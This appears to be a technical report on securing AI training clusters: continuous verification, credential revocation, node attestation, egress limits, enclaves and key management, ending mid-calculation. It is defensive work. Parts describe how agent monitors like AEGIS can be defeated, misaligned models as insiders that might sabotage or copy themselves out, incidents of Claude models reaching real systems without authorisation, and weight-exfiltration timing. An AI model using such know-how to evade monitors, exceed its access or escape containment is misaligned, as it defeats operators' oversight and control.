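Under NIST's sixth tenet, checks continue while a session is open. In the model that Rose and colleagues describe, the policy engine can revoke an earlier approval, and the policy administrator then tells the enforcement point to close the connection. An office session might last an afternoon, but a training job can keep one open for two months. An operator who promises "continuous verification" of such a job could mean any of four checks:

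1. The user who started the job is still entitled to run it.
2. The job's own credential is still valid.
3. Every node is still in its approved state.
4. The job is still behaving as its owner authorized, for example by reading only its own files.

A job's certificate, the security of its nodes and its owner's standing can fail separately. For example, an engineer may resign while their job runs normally on healthy nodes with a fresh certificate, or an intruder may take over a node whose job has a valid certificate and an owner in good standing.

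### When the login expires but the job keeps running

On Isambard-AI, a researcher's certificate lasts 12 hours and their Slurm jobs carry on after it expires, which is normal. Where file servers accept a numeric user ID, a running job needs nothing more from the person who started it, so closing that person's account may not affect the job. If a departure is supposed to affect running jobs, the operator has to link staff records to the scheduler.

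A job needs a live credential when its storage requires Kerberos. At TU Delft, Slurm runs each job with a stored copy of the user's ticket, which the user must renew while the job is waiting or running. Users can automate the renewal, but the automation stops working when they change their password, which they must do at least every six months. A routine password change could therefore prevent a healthy job from saving its next checkpoint. At the physics laboratory CERN, the batch system instead keeps each job's tickets and storage tokens up to date while the job runs.

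A large training run usually belongs to a team, which may include dozens of people, so it shouldn't necessarily stop when the engineer who submitted it leaves. It seems better to attach the job's workload identity to the project and name a second person responsible for the job. When the engineer leaves, they lose the ability to change the job or read its output, but the job continues.

### Renewing the job's credential

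A thief can use a stolen Kerberos ticket until it expires, so a ticket that lasts for weeks is dangerous. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) says that issuing a series of short tickets would be worse, because the job would need lasting access to the user's secret key to request them.

Renewable Kerberos tickets are a compromise between short-lived and long-lived tickets. Each one has two expiry times. Before the first, the job presents its ticket to the Kerberos server and receives a replacement with a new session key. The server can first check a "hot list" of tickets reported stolen and refuse to renew any on it. After the second expiry time, the ticket can no longer be renewed and the user has to log in again.

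A program called AUKS manages Kerberos tickets for jobs on some Slurm clusters. Slides from the OpenAFS Workshop (2024) describe a central service that stores one ticket per user, a second program that renews the tickets, and a Slurm plugin that fetches the user's ticket when a job runs. An administrator can remove a user's ticket from the store with one command. In *Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI*, a thread on Slurm's mailing list, one site reports using AUKS with storage that requires a ticket even to open a home directory.

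The later expiry time can be too short for a long training run. MIT CSAIL's *Long-Running and Uninterrupted Sessions* lists a limit of 16 days for most users. A 54-day run would need four tickets in a row, so someone would have to log in again three times. TU Delft avoids the limit by storing a keytab, a file that contains the user's key, but Neuman considers this kind of lasting access the greater risk.

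SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, lets a program get credentials without the user's key. The program asks a service on its node, which identifies it from information about the running process. The service then supplies a private key and a short-lived certificate and replaces both automatically. The certificates last one hour by default, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*. Renewing them puts little load on the issuer. A job with 10,000 GPUs runs on about 1,250 eight-GPU nodes, and replacing one certificate per node every half hour takes fewer than one request a second.

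The issuer revokes the identity by no longer renewing its certificate, and the last one expires within the hour. However, SPIFFE depends on programs being isolated well enough that one can't steal another's credentials, and root access on a node defeats that isolation. Expiry also affects only services that check the certificate. NCCL doesn't check it, so a job's workers can keep exchanging gradients long after their certificates have expired.

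### Attesting a node again

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificate chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in it has been revoked. If none has, the verifier requests a signed report that identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. The user can set the GPU to its ready state once all the checks succeed. NVIDIA can therefore withdraw trust from a particular GPU by revoking its certificate, but a restart may depend on reaching NVIDIA's service.

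An attestation report from the start of a job becomes less useful as the weeks pass. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, a system in which each encrypted virtual machine attests when it boots and again about every 72 minutes. At that rate, 1,250 nodes would require about 17 checks a minute.

Repeating attestation during a job may not reveal an intruder, because the report mostly covers what the machine loaded when it started. Someone who breaks in later through a kernel flaw may leave the report unchanged. Repeated attestation is better at detecting a node that has restarted with different software or is running a version the operator no longer approves.

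All the nodes in a job usually run the same software, so if an operator removes a flawed driver from the approved list, every node will fail its next check. On Targon's schedule, the whole job would lose its approval within 72 minutes. The operator should normally set a deadline for installing the new version, and withdraw approval for the old one immediately only if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

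### How often training jobs restart

Large jobs restart so often that an operator may not need to interrupt them just to check the nodes. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, 47 of them planned. Only three incidents needed significant manual work, so any new check at a restart must also run automatically.

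Newer figures come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, also at Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. For 100,000 GPUs they estimate a failure every 18 minutes. (Scaling up the smaller job's rate would give one about every 50 minutes.) *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate based on network links alone. If each link fails once in five years on average, the expected time to the first failure among 100,000 links is

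$$\frac{5 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}}{100{,}000} \approx 0.44 \text{ hours, or 26 minutes}$$

Small clusters restart much less often. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs. But hardware is only one cause of restarts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in 10 days, partly because engineers kept changing the training method.

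| Job | GPUs | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days |
| ByteDance | 1,000 | 8.6 hours |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 2.8 hours |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours, with eight GPUs per server |
| Meta, estimate | 100,000 | 18 minutes |

A restart counts as verification only if the restart software requests a new access decision. If the software reuses the approval from the job's first day, 466 restarts add no security. Attestation need not lengthen the restart. ByteDance keeps standby machines ready and runs self-checks on them before they join a job, so an operator could attest them during those checks.

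Of the incidents ByteDance recorded over three months, 17.3% were manual restarts to change code or data. A job approved on the first day may be running quite different code by the third week, so a restart with new code should trigger a new review of the job's permissions.

Meta's newest design makes restarts less useful as checks on the whole job. It divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, called replicas, that each hold a full copy of the model. When a node fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue training. With a failure every 18 minutes, each replica would still restart about every three to six hours on average. Some would go much longer without a restart by chance, so a time limit like Targon's is still needed.

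The design also adds a new route to the weights. A recovering replica gets the current state directly from servers with healthy GPUs instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. This transfer bypasses any gateway in front of the file system, so the job needs a separate rule about which nodes may request the state.

### A new authorization at each checkpoint

Checkpoints give the operator a more regular schedule than failures do. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes or 100 training steps as typical intervals. Salpekar and colleagues also save every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes at about 20 seconds a step.

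The storage policy service could check the job a few minutes before each save, so that the GPUs don't have to wait for the result. It would check that the project is still entitled to run the job, the credential is current, every node has attested recently, and monitoring has raised no alarm. If all four checks pass, the service permits the save and lets the job continue until the next one. Otherwise, it can permit one last save and have the scheduler stop the job afterwards.

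The service has to check every node, including those that aren't writing to storage. In Meta's design, only one replica saves the model because the others hold identical copies, so checking only the nodes that contact storage would miss most of the cluster.

A final save is also risky if an intruder may have altered the weights. The gateway should put it in a separate directory and keep the earlier checkpoints, so engineers can compare them with the new one before anyone resumes training from it.

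### What revocation has to reach

Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. Closing the user's account is easy, but a running job leaves access open in several other places.

The first step is to withdraw the tokens. The operator can delete the ticket from the AUKS store, add it to the hot list and tell the certificate issuer to stop renewing. But the copies already on the nodes work until they expire, unless each service checks a list of withdrawn credentials.

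Connections can stay open after the tokens used to open them expire. Many services check a credential only when a connection opens, and some Kerberos services let the connection continue after the ticket expires. The RDMA connections between nodes may never have depended on a credential. A DPU or switch has to close those, so the fabric policy service needs a record of the rules it issued for each job.

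A node with mounted storage can keep reading files after revocation. The operator can't rely on the node to unmount the storage, because an intruder may control its operating system, so the storage servers or the gateway must refuse the node's requests.

Once a job has decrypted a checkpoint, the key and the weights are in its memory, where a key service can't delete them. To remove them, the operator has to stop the job and clear its memory. If somebody may have copied the key, the operator also has to re-encrypt the files with a new one.

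The user may have other jobs in the queue that will start after the revocation. Neuman warns against leaving valid tickets in a batch queue and describes postdated tickets as the alternative. These stay inactive until the job starts, and the Kerberos server checks whether anyone has reported a ticket stolen before activating it. The operator must also pass the revocation to the restart software. Lablup's software typically tried again 11 minutes after a failed restart, so similar software could restart a job soon after somebody shut it down on purpose.

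Nothing on this list recovers a copy of the weights that has already left the cluster.

### Stopping now or at the next checkpoint

Suppose a job uses 10,000 GPUs and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. An order to stop can arrive at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys 15 minutes of work:

$$10{,}000 \text{ GPUs} \times 0.25 \text{ hours} = 2{,}500 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

If revoking access immediately stops a 10,000-GPU job that checkpoints every 30 minutes, the job loses 2,500 GPU-hours of work on average and 5,000 at worst. Restarting adds about 1,700 GPU-hours if it takes 10 minutes, the most that Salpekar and colleagues report for 100,000 GPUs. Waiting for the next checkpoint avoids the lost work but not the restart time, and leaves the access open for up to 30 minutes.

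Whether to wait depends on what the job could do in that time. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the lost work costs $7,500. Let $p$ be the chance that waiting lets a thief take the model, and $L$ the loss if that happens. Stopping immediately is worthwhile if

$$p \times L > \$7{,}500$$

For a model worth $100 million, a chance of about one in 13,000 is enough. Half an hour is also far longer than a thief needs, since one could have copied out the weights of a 102-billion-parameter model over Isambard-AI's 2024 connection in 82 seconds.

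False alarms weaken the apparent case for stopping the job at every alarm. Each immediate stop takes about 25 minutes, including the restart, so ten false alarms a day would take more than four hours, or 17% of the training time.

Closing the routes out of the cluster avoids much of this conflict. The DPUs can block outside connections and the storage gateway can block reads of old checkpoints while the workers keep exchanging gradients. This makes waiting much safer, although a compromised node could still damage the model.

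The operator can also trigger an extra checkpoint immediately. If storage is fast enough to save the model in a minute, this loses almost no work and leaves access open for only a minute or two. It works only if the training program responds to the request, so it is better suited to a job whose owner has lost their access rights than to one that an intruder may control.

Saving more often reduces the loss in every case. Wan and colleagues saved after every step with less than 0.9% overhead by keeping backups on other machines in the same job. On 10,000 GPUs, 0.9% is about 2,200 GPU-hours a day, slightly less than the work lost in one average stop. Hardware failures interrupt a large job several times a day anyway, so the overhead is easy to justify. The backups help less if the operator has to clear every machine that holds them.

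The reason for a revocation should therefore determine how quickly the job stops.

| What has failed | Reasonable response | Cost to the job |
|---|---|---|
| The user is no longer entitled, but the project is | Transfer responsibility; remove the user's access | None |
| The project is no longer entitled | Close routes out; save and stop | Almost no lost work |
| The credential may be stolen | Withdraw it and issue a new one | None if services accept the replacement |
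| A node has outdated software | Replace it at the next checkpoint or failure | One restart at most |
| A node has unknown firmware | Cut it off immediately | Up to 30 minutes' work, plus a restart |
| The job behaves unexpectedly | Close routes out, then investigate | None at first |

Meta's replicas make cutting off one node much less disruptive. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues reduced the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to three, and the healthy replicas didn't have to return to an earlier checkpoint. An operator who can remove a suspicious node with a three-minute delay has less reason to leave it running.

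### AEGIS and the job's behaviour

A valid credential on an approved node doesn't show that a program is still doing its assigned work. *Attestation is All You Need* introduces AEGIS, a prototype that monitors AI agents on supercomputers for signs that an attacker has hijacked them.

AEGIS starts from a profile of what the agent may do, covering files, network addresses, tools, running time, memory, and the movement of data between projects. A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job number so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

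A monitoring program on each node uses eBPF to record which files the agent opens, how much data it reads and writes, its network connections and the programs it starts. By default, the monitor sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and also looks for suspicious patterns across several agents, since two agents can pass data to each other while each appears harmless on its own.

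AEGIS's response depends on how serious the violation is. It limits the agent's processor time and memory for a minor violation, removes the agent's access to shared files for a moderate one, and has Slurm suspend the job for a severe one. For a critical violation, AEGIS ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Tests of the prototype ran on a single 256-core server, with four classes of attack and three trials of each. AEGIS detected every attack, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay grew with the reporting interval, reaching five seconds when reports came every 10 seconds. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS detected all four classes with signature matching, which looks for known attack patterns, but only three without it. Signature matching is off by default.

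AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, an actual false-alarm rate of 7% per action would still produce no alerts about one time in 20. Even a 1% rate would be intolerable on a busy cluster.

The paper describes other limits. AEGIS can't catch a violation that its profile doesn't forbid, and an attack can do some damage before the response arrives. It trusts the node's kernel and the scheduler, so an intruder with root could defeat it. The central verifier isn't yet ready for thousands of nodes.

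A training job would also need different responses. Slowing one agent is a mild penalty, but slowing one worker delays every other worker in the job, and removing its file access could make the next checkpoint fail. Blocking routes out of the cluster would be a better first step. AEGIS's monitor also can't observe RDMA transfers. It could detect a training process opening the wrong file or contacting an unfamiliar address, but not sending a false gradient.

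### Revocation as a means of sabotage

If a system can stop an expensive training run in seconds, an angry administrator could use it to ruin the run, and so could an intruder who has learned how to set off the alarms. The system could also stop a run when there is no attacker. Rose and colleagues warn that automated enforcement can mistake innocent activity for an attack, and they recommend regular analysis to correct these mistakes.

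The objection is weak where revocation affects a single node. Anyone with root on one node of an ordinary training job can already stop the job by crashing that node, and faulty hardware does the same every few hours at Meta's scale. Cluster-wide revocation powers are more worrying, because whoever holds them can stop every job and stop them again after each restart. In the example above, stopping the job just before every checkpoint would prevent it from making any progress.

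Requiring two people to approve a full stop makes it much harder for a single administrator to halt a job improperly. But if the second person takes 10 minutes to respond, a thief with an open connection could finish well before then. One person, or the software alone, should therefore be able to block outbound network routes and access to old checkpoints, since the training job can keep running without either. Stopping the whole job or revoking a project's credentials can wait for the second approval. The two approvers need separate hardware keys, or one stolen laptop could supply both approvals.

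The operator can also limit how many nodes the software removes without human approval. The limit might be five nodes an hour, the number of spares available. This would contain the damage if somebody deleted the current driver from the approved list by mistake. It would also slow the response to an intruder who had taken over 50 nodes, so two people should be able to lift the limit quickly.

The revocation system should never have permission to delete or overwrite checkpoints. A saboteur who gains control of it can then delay the training run but can't destroy it.

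## One trusted enclave or enforcement at every node

An enclave is a group of machines that trust each other and sit behind one shared enforcement point. Rose and colleagues accept enclaves as a way to deploy zero trust, and consider them useful when the machines serve a single business function or can't work with individual gateways, as with some old databases. A training cluster arguably fits both descriptions, since its nodes may all run one job and RDMA traffic between them can't pass through a gateway.

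Rose and colleagues also warn that, in the enclave model, a gateway around a collection of machines may not be able to protect each one individually, and users may see resources that they have no right to use. Elsewhere they advise against treating an entire private network as an implicit trust zone, and say every machine should act as if an attacker were already on the network. An enclave is compatible with that advice when it is a small part of the network. But an AI laboratory's cluster may hold nearly everything worth stealing, so an operator could follow the enclave model exactly and still have the large implicit trust zone that zero trust was supposed to remove.

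### The case for a single enclave

If one organisation devotes its whole cluster to one training run, there is no other tenant to protect. Every node has the same owner, software and rights, so a policy engine would make the same access decision for any two nodes. This holds until the run ends and the operator divides the cluster among dozens of experiments.

The nodes also have to share gradients under any policy, and an enforcement point that can never refuse a request adds little protection. However, sharing gradients is different from sharing weights, and some training jobs never send most of the weights to any one node.

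Speed is another argument for a single trusted enclave. Asad and Grunseid measured a 13% slowdown from encryption on one server. If encryption slowed a 54-day job on 10,000 GPUs by the same percentage, the job would need an extra 1.7 million GPU-hours, or about $5 million at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour. This is a reason not to encrypt traffic inside the enclave, but only a weak reason not to block unwanted connections, since a network card can apply a stored rule with little or no delay.

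Finally, a thief has to get the weights out of the cluster. If the operator can slow that transfer enough at the boundary, it may not matter much how freely the thief can move around inside. This is the most persuasive part of the case for a single trusted enclave, because it still holds after the nodes have been compromised.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on the data that leaves a protected area. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, whose weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying them takes

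$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{9} \text{ bits per second}} = 16{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

At 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 18.5 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The limit holds even if an intruder controls every node, as long as they cannot compromise the device that enforces it.

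The idea became prominent in 2024. That year RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined the five security levels that later proposals use. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, also from 2024, worked out the argument for servers that answer users' questions. It proposed putting several independent counters, built from different hardware, on the outgoing cable, and using a cable that can't carry data faster than the limit. It gave a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply prevent anyone from extracting the weights unless they defeated the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence.

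Training should be easier to protect this way than the question-answering server Redwood Research considered. Such a server sends text to users all day, while a training job sends out little except logs, measurements and checkpoints. Only the checkpoints are large. At 10 megabits per second, the 1.4-terabyte checkpoint of a 102-billion-parameter model would take 13 days to leave, and some jobs save one every half hour. A laboratory with this limit can't copy checkpoints to a commercial storage service the way the *K2-Horizon* team did. It has to keep its backups and evaluation machines inside, or carry encrypted drives out of the building.

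Redwood Research proposed nested data centres for a similar reason. The inner one holds the weights, approved researchers work in an intermediate one, and the outer one handles public traffic. Researchers can exchange large amounts of data with the model without sending it outside. In NIST's terms, this is an enclave inside a larger enclave, with a separate limit at each boundary.

Laboratories have begun to use egress limits. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" ones around the systems that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. Unusual bandwidth use can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic aims to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to finish before somebody noticed. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond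 to attacks.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface, where the operator can look for attempts to extract the weights. The operator could also add rate limits if theft through that interface proves practical. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match an incoming request. That rule would suit a training cluster less well, because a training job sends out logs that no one requested.

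*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes the enclave approach furthest. The draft standard is for the highest of RAND's security levels, at which a laboratory should be able to resist an operation comparable to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. It places every system that touches the weights in a "Weight Enclave", inside a larger network with no outside connections. Hardware limits the data leaving the enclave, and this limit should hold even if nobody detects a theft. Each enclave must fit in one building and may not have a network connection to another enclave. Larger transfers travel on encrypted drives.

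This could rule out training one model across several sites, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. They speculate about a form of training in which staff carry gradients between sites once a day. They also say the cap assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where this isn't true, a laboratory needs other controls.

It isn't clear how soon a working laboratory could operate like this. Anthropic's safety roadmap said in May 2026 that, after initial discussions, the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October the company had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. The prototypes didn't include physical security of the same standard.

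### What an egress limit leaves open

The size of the weights protects them less than it seems to. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink weights to a sixteenth of their size or less with little loss of quality. At a sixteenth of the size, a transfer that would have taken 18.5 days takes 28 hours.

An operator could restore the 18.5 days by lowering the limit to about 0.6 megabits per second. That still allows nearly 7 gigabytes a day, which is probably enough for text logs. But over a 54-day training run it adds up to more than 360 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the compressed model. For a job this long, a limit on speed only gives the operator more time to detect a theft. The operator also needs a limit on the total data sent, or somebody who investigates when outgoing traffic stays near the cap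 for days.

An egress limit does not protect algorithmic insights, meaning a laboratory's knowledge of how to train a good model. These are small, and a later RAND report points out that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Nor does an egress limit prevent sabotage, since an intruder can damage the model without sending anything out. Redwood Research adds that an intruder could run the model in place, without anyone monitoring its answers.

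The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to decline. A thief could take a copy from one of those machines without crossing the cluster's boundary, and so could an employee with a portable drive.

### The case for checks at every node

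The argument for one trusted enclave that relies on a single owner fails when several tenants share a cluster. An intruder who compromises one tenant is already inside the enclave the others use, and an egress limit around the whole building doesn't stop one tenant from reading another's files. Clusters are also likely to take on more tenants. Lee (2025), in *HPC STX Outbrief*, summarizes a meeting of about 60 security professionals from US government supercomputing and reports that rising system costs had increased interest in sharing machines.

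Insiders are a problem even with one tenant, because the gateway correctly lets them in. RAND describes how a spy service can recruit an employee without revealing who it is. It might pose as a business contact and ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, then threaten to report the employee unless they do more. Two-person approval for access to the weights, which Anthropic uses alongside its egress limits, makes it harder for a recruited employee to steal them. Node-level rules help by restricting what each employee's jobs can contact, but they don't stop the administrators who write the rules.

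AI agents are a newer kind of insider. Researchers use them to write and run experiments, and some training methods have the model run its own code. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or hijacked model as a distinct insider threat that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. To keep the Weight Enclaves trusted, their design runs experiments conducted by AI models outside them and allows only signed code inside.

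When an agent's containment depends on one boundary, a single misconfiguration can let it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. A training cluster's gateway can be misconfigured too, although these incidents did not involve one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August risk report also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

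Scale makes it unlikely that every node stays secure. Suppose that each of 2,000 nodes has a 0.1% chance of compromise during a training run, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gets into at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

To bring the 86% risk below 5%, the operator would have to reduce the risk at each node to about one in 39,000. Planning for a compromised node is more realistic. Enforcement at every node doesn't lower the 86% either, but it can limit what an intruder reaches next.

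In practice the risks aren't independent, because the nodes run the same software. If a single kernel flaw exposes all 2,000 nodes, checks that run in each node's operating system fail together. Checks on DPUs or switches can keep working, so they offer more protection than the same rules enforced on the host.

Node-level enforcement also has to be manageable. Rose and colleagues advise that the gateways protecting small groups of resources should be able to change their rules as threats and work change. They call simple firewalls a very poor choice because of the work of administering them. On a cluster, 2,000 sets of rules may change with every job, and a mistake in any of them can stop the job. An operator who can't generate the rules automatically from the scheduler's records is probably safer with fewer boundaries.

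Thiergart and colleagues combine the two approaches. Besides the cap at the boundary, they want the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to encrypt everything they send to each other and to protect their own memory from the host. Current products don't fully meet this requirement. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the CPU.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, also calls for both kinds of protection. It lists zero-trust architecture as a way to prevent unauthorised network access, and output rate limits as a way to prevent theft of unreleased weights. Its security measures don't specify how large a trusted zone may be.

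### What one compromised node reveals

How much node-level rules can protect depends on how the training job divides the model. Take the 2-terabyte model on 2,000 nodes again.

In fully sharded data parallelism, each node permanently stores only a small share of the weights, here about 1 gigabyte. Just before a node computes each layer, it gathers the missing parts of that layer from its peers, and it discards them afterwards. The whole model therefore passes through every node's memory during a single training step.

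An intruder who can read GPU memory on one such node can see all the weights without contacting another machine. Node-level rules can't prevent this, because the layers arrive over connections the job needs. The argument that the nodes share everything anyway is correct here, so the useful protections are an egress limit and confidential computing.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. With 16 stages, a node in one stage holds a sixteenth of the layers, or 125 gigabytes. It passes its intermediate results to the next stage and never needs the other stages' weights. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer, and operators usually keep it within one server or rack. Root access to a server that holds all the slices exposes the complete layers, but if the slices are spread over the 18 servers of a Vera Rubin rack, each server holds only an eighteenth of each layer.

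Large jobs often combine these methods, and what one node reveals then depends on the combination.

| How the job divides the model | Weights stored on one node | Weights that pass through it in a step |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded over 2,000 nodes | 1 GB | 2 TB, the whole model |
| 16 pipeline stages, each on one node, with 125 copies of the model | 125 GB | The same 125 GB |
| 16 pipeline stages, each fully sharded over 125 nodes | 1 GB | 125 GB |
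| Tensor slices over the 18 servers of a rack | 111 GB | The same 111 GB |

To assemble a model that the job has split into 16 stages, an intruder needs at least one node in every stage. At the 0.1% risk used above, a given stage of 125 nodes has about a 12% chance of containing an independently compromised node, and the chance that all 16 stages do is practically zero. So the intruder would realistically have to move from the first node to others.

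Node-level rules help limit an intruder's movement between nodes. A pipeline node mainly needs to contact the stages immediately before and after its own, and the nodes that train the same layers. If its DPU blocks other connections, an intruder has to break into one stage after another, with a chance of detection each time. In a single enclave, the intruder could attack all the stages directly.

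Storage permissions can undo this protection. If every node may read the complete checkpoint, compromising one node is enough to get the whole model, however the job divides it. The storage gateway should therefore let each node read only its own stage's files. When a spare node replaces a failed one, it needs permission to read the files for the stage it is joining. If engineers want to restart with a different number of stages, a separate job with access to all the files can convert the checkpoint first.

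Engineers choose a form of parallelism for speed and memory, and probably few would accept a slower job to hide weights from its own nodes. The operator should still find out which form a job uses before adding node-level rules inside it.

### Enclaves for a job, a tenant or a rack

An operator can also draw boundaries around groups of nodes, a middle option between one enclave and 2,000 separate nodes. Rose and colleagues allow this in their model of micro-segmentation, which puts a gateway in front of either a single resource or a small group of related ones.

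A per-job enclave includes the nodes the scheduler has assigned to one job, and it disappears when the job ends. The virtual networks on Isambard-AI's fabric already work this way. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) points out that no two users may hold the same virtual network number at the same time, so some system must track the numbers. If it assigns the same number to two jobs at once, they end up in the same enclave.

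According to Watson and colleagues, per-job enclaves work best when each job has whole nodes, because containers on the same node ordinarily share its fabric devices.

The benefit depends on the number of jobs. If eight 250-node jobs share the 2,000-node cluster, the chance that a given job has a compromised node in its enclave falls from 86% to 22%. If one job takes all the nodes, its enclave is the whole cluster and the chance stays at 86%.

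A per-tenant enclave can cover a tenant's logins, storage and network together. The operator doesn't have to rebuild it for each job, so there are fewer changes that could go wrong. But if a laboratory counts as one tenant, its most valuable model and a new employee's first experiment share an enclave. The laboratory could instead treat each project as a tenant. The professionals at the meeting Lee describes preferred to share machines among tenants at the same security level, and wanted vendors to supply fabrics designed for several tenants. Sharing at the same level is sensible because a failed boundary does less harm when both sides hold equally sensitive data.

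The fast links inside a rack can also define an enclave. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes the "Virtual Pod" in UALink, a standard for connecting accelerators. An accelerator can belong to only one Virtual Pod at a time, and the pod's routing excludes all accelerators outside it. NVLink systems offer similar partitions. These boundaries control access, but tenants who can't read each other's data may still slow each other down by competing for the same switch.

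Within a single job, per-rack enclaves make sense if their boundaries match how the model is divided. When each pipeline stage fills a rack, mostly intermediate results cross between racks, and an intruder in one rack doesn't receive the other stages' weights. When the job is fully sharded across racks, the whole model crosses every boundary at each step, so the extra enclaves protect very little.

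An operator can't solve this by limiting egress from each rack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limiting bandwidth between small pods of chips to prevent large training runs. If exchanging gradients took 10 hours, few people would try to train across the pods. At 10 megabits per second, one full set of gradients for a 102-billion-parameter model would take 45 hours to send. Bandwidth limits therefore belong at the outer edge of a job, and boundaries inside it have to rely on rules about who may connect.

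### Which conditions favour each arrangement

| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | One organisation, one long job, fully sharded weights, little outgoing data, no agents inside | An intruder on one node can attack all the others |
| One per tenant | Several organisations or projects with stable membership | Sensitive and routine jobs of one tenant share an enclave |
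| One per job | Many jobs at once, each on whole nodes | No benefit when one job fills the cluster |
| One per rack | Pipeline stages or tensor groups that fit inside a rack | Little benefit when the job gathers layers across racks |
| Every node | Tenants that share racks, agents or untrusted code inside, DPUs already installed | Thousands of rule sets, and no control over what permitted traffic contains |

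A laboratory running one fully sharded job should start with the egress limit, since it protects the weights however many nodes an intruder controls. The laboratory should next move agents and the code they write onto separate machines. Rules for individual nodes inside the job can wait, unless the laboratory uses pipeline stages. A national facility with hundreds of projects should start with boundaries between tenants and jobs. It would have difficulty imposing a tight egress limit because its users need to download their results.

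## Releasing keys for weights and checkpoints by policy

Egress limits and network boundaries protect the weights only while the operator knows where all the copies are. A job may save a checkpoint every half hour, and copies end up in backups, on evaluation machines and on failed drives returned to the supplier. If the job encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the nodes, all these copies are useless without a key, and the operator can concentrate on who gets the key.

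A key management service (KMS) stores encryption keys and releases or uses them according to policy. It can act as a policy enforcement point without handling much data, because a key is typically 32 bytes long and the encrypted file can take whatever route is fastest. A storage gateway may have to carry terabytes.

Encryption also partly makes up for the weakness in NFS and Lustre. An intruder who reports another user's ID can still fetch that user's checkpoint but can't read it. They may still be able to delete it, so the operator also needs storage permissions.

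### Data keys and master keys

Envelope encryption means encrypting one key with another, as Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* defines it. A large checkpoint is split into shards, and in the simplest case each node writes one. The node creates a random data key, encrypts its shard with it, and has the data key encrypted under a master key. It then stores the encrypted data key beside the shard and erases the unencrypted copy. To read the shard, a node sends the encrypted data key to the KMS, which decrypts the key if the policy allows.

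The master key never leaves the KMS. Operators often keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that does the encryption internally and doesn't export its keys.

The two layers can use different kinds of encryption. AWS's *About data encryption* gives the example of a symmetric cipher for the data and a public-key method for the data key. This suits a training job because any node can encrypt a data key with the public key, but only the KMS can decrypt it. A node can therefore save a checkpoint without contacting the KMS or gaining the right to read older ones. The job should also sign each shard, because otherwise anyone with the public key could forge a checkpoint that decrypts correctly.

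### Encrypting a 14-terabyte checkpoint

Take a model with a trillion parameters. For each parameter, a common checkpoint format stores 2 bytes for the weight used in most calculations, 4 bytes for a more precise copy, and 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, a widely used optimiser. If 1,000 nodes share the work and one processor core on each encrypts 2 gigabytes a second, then

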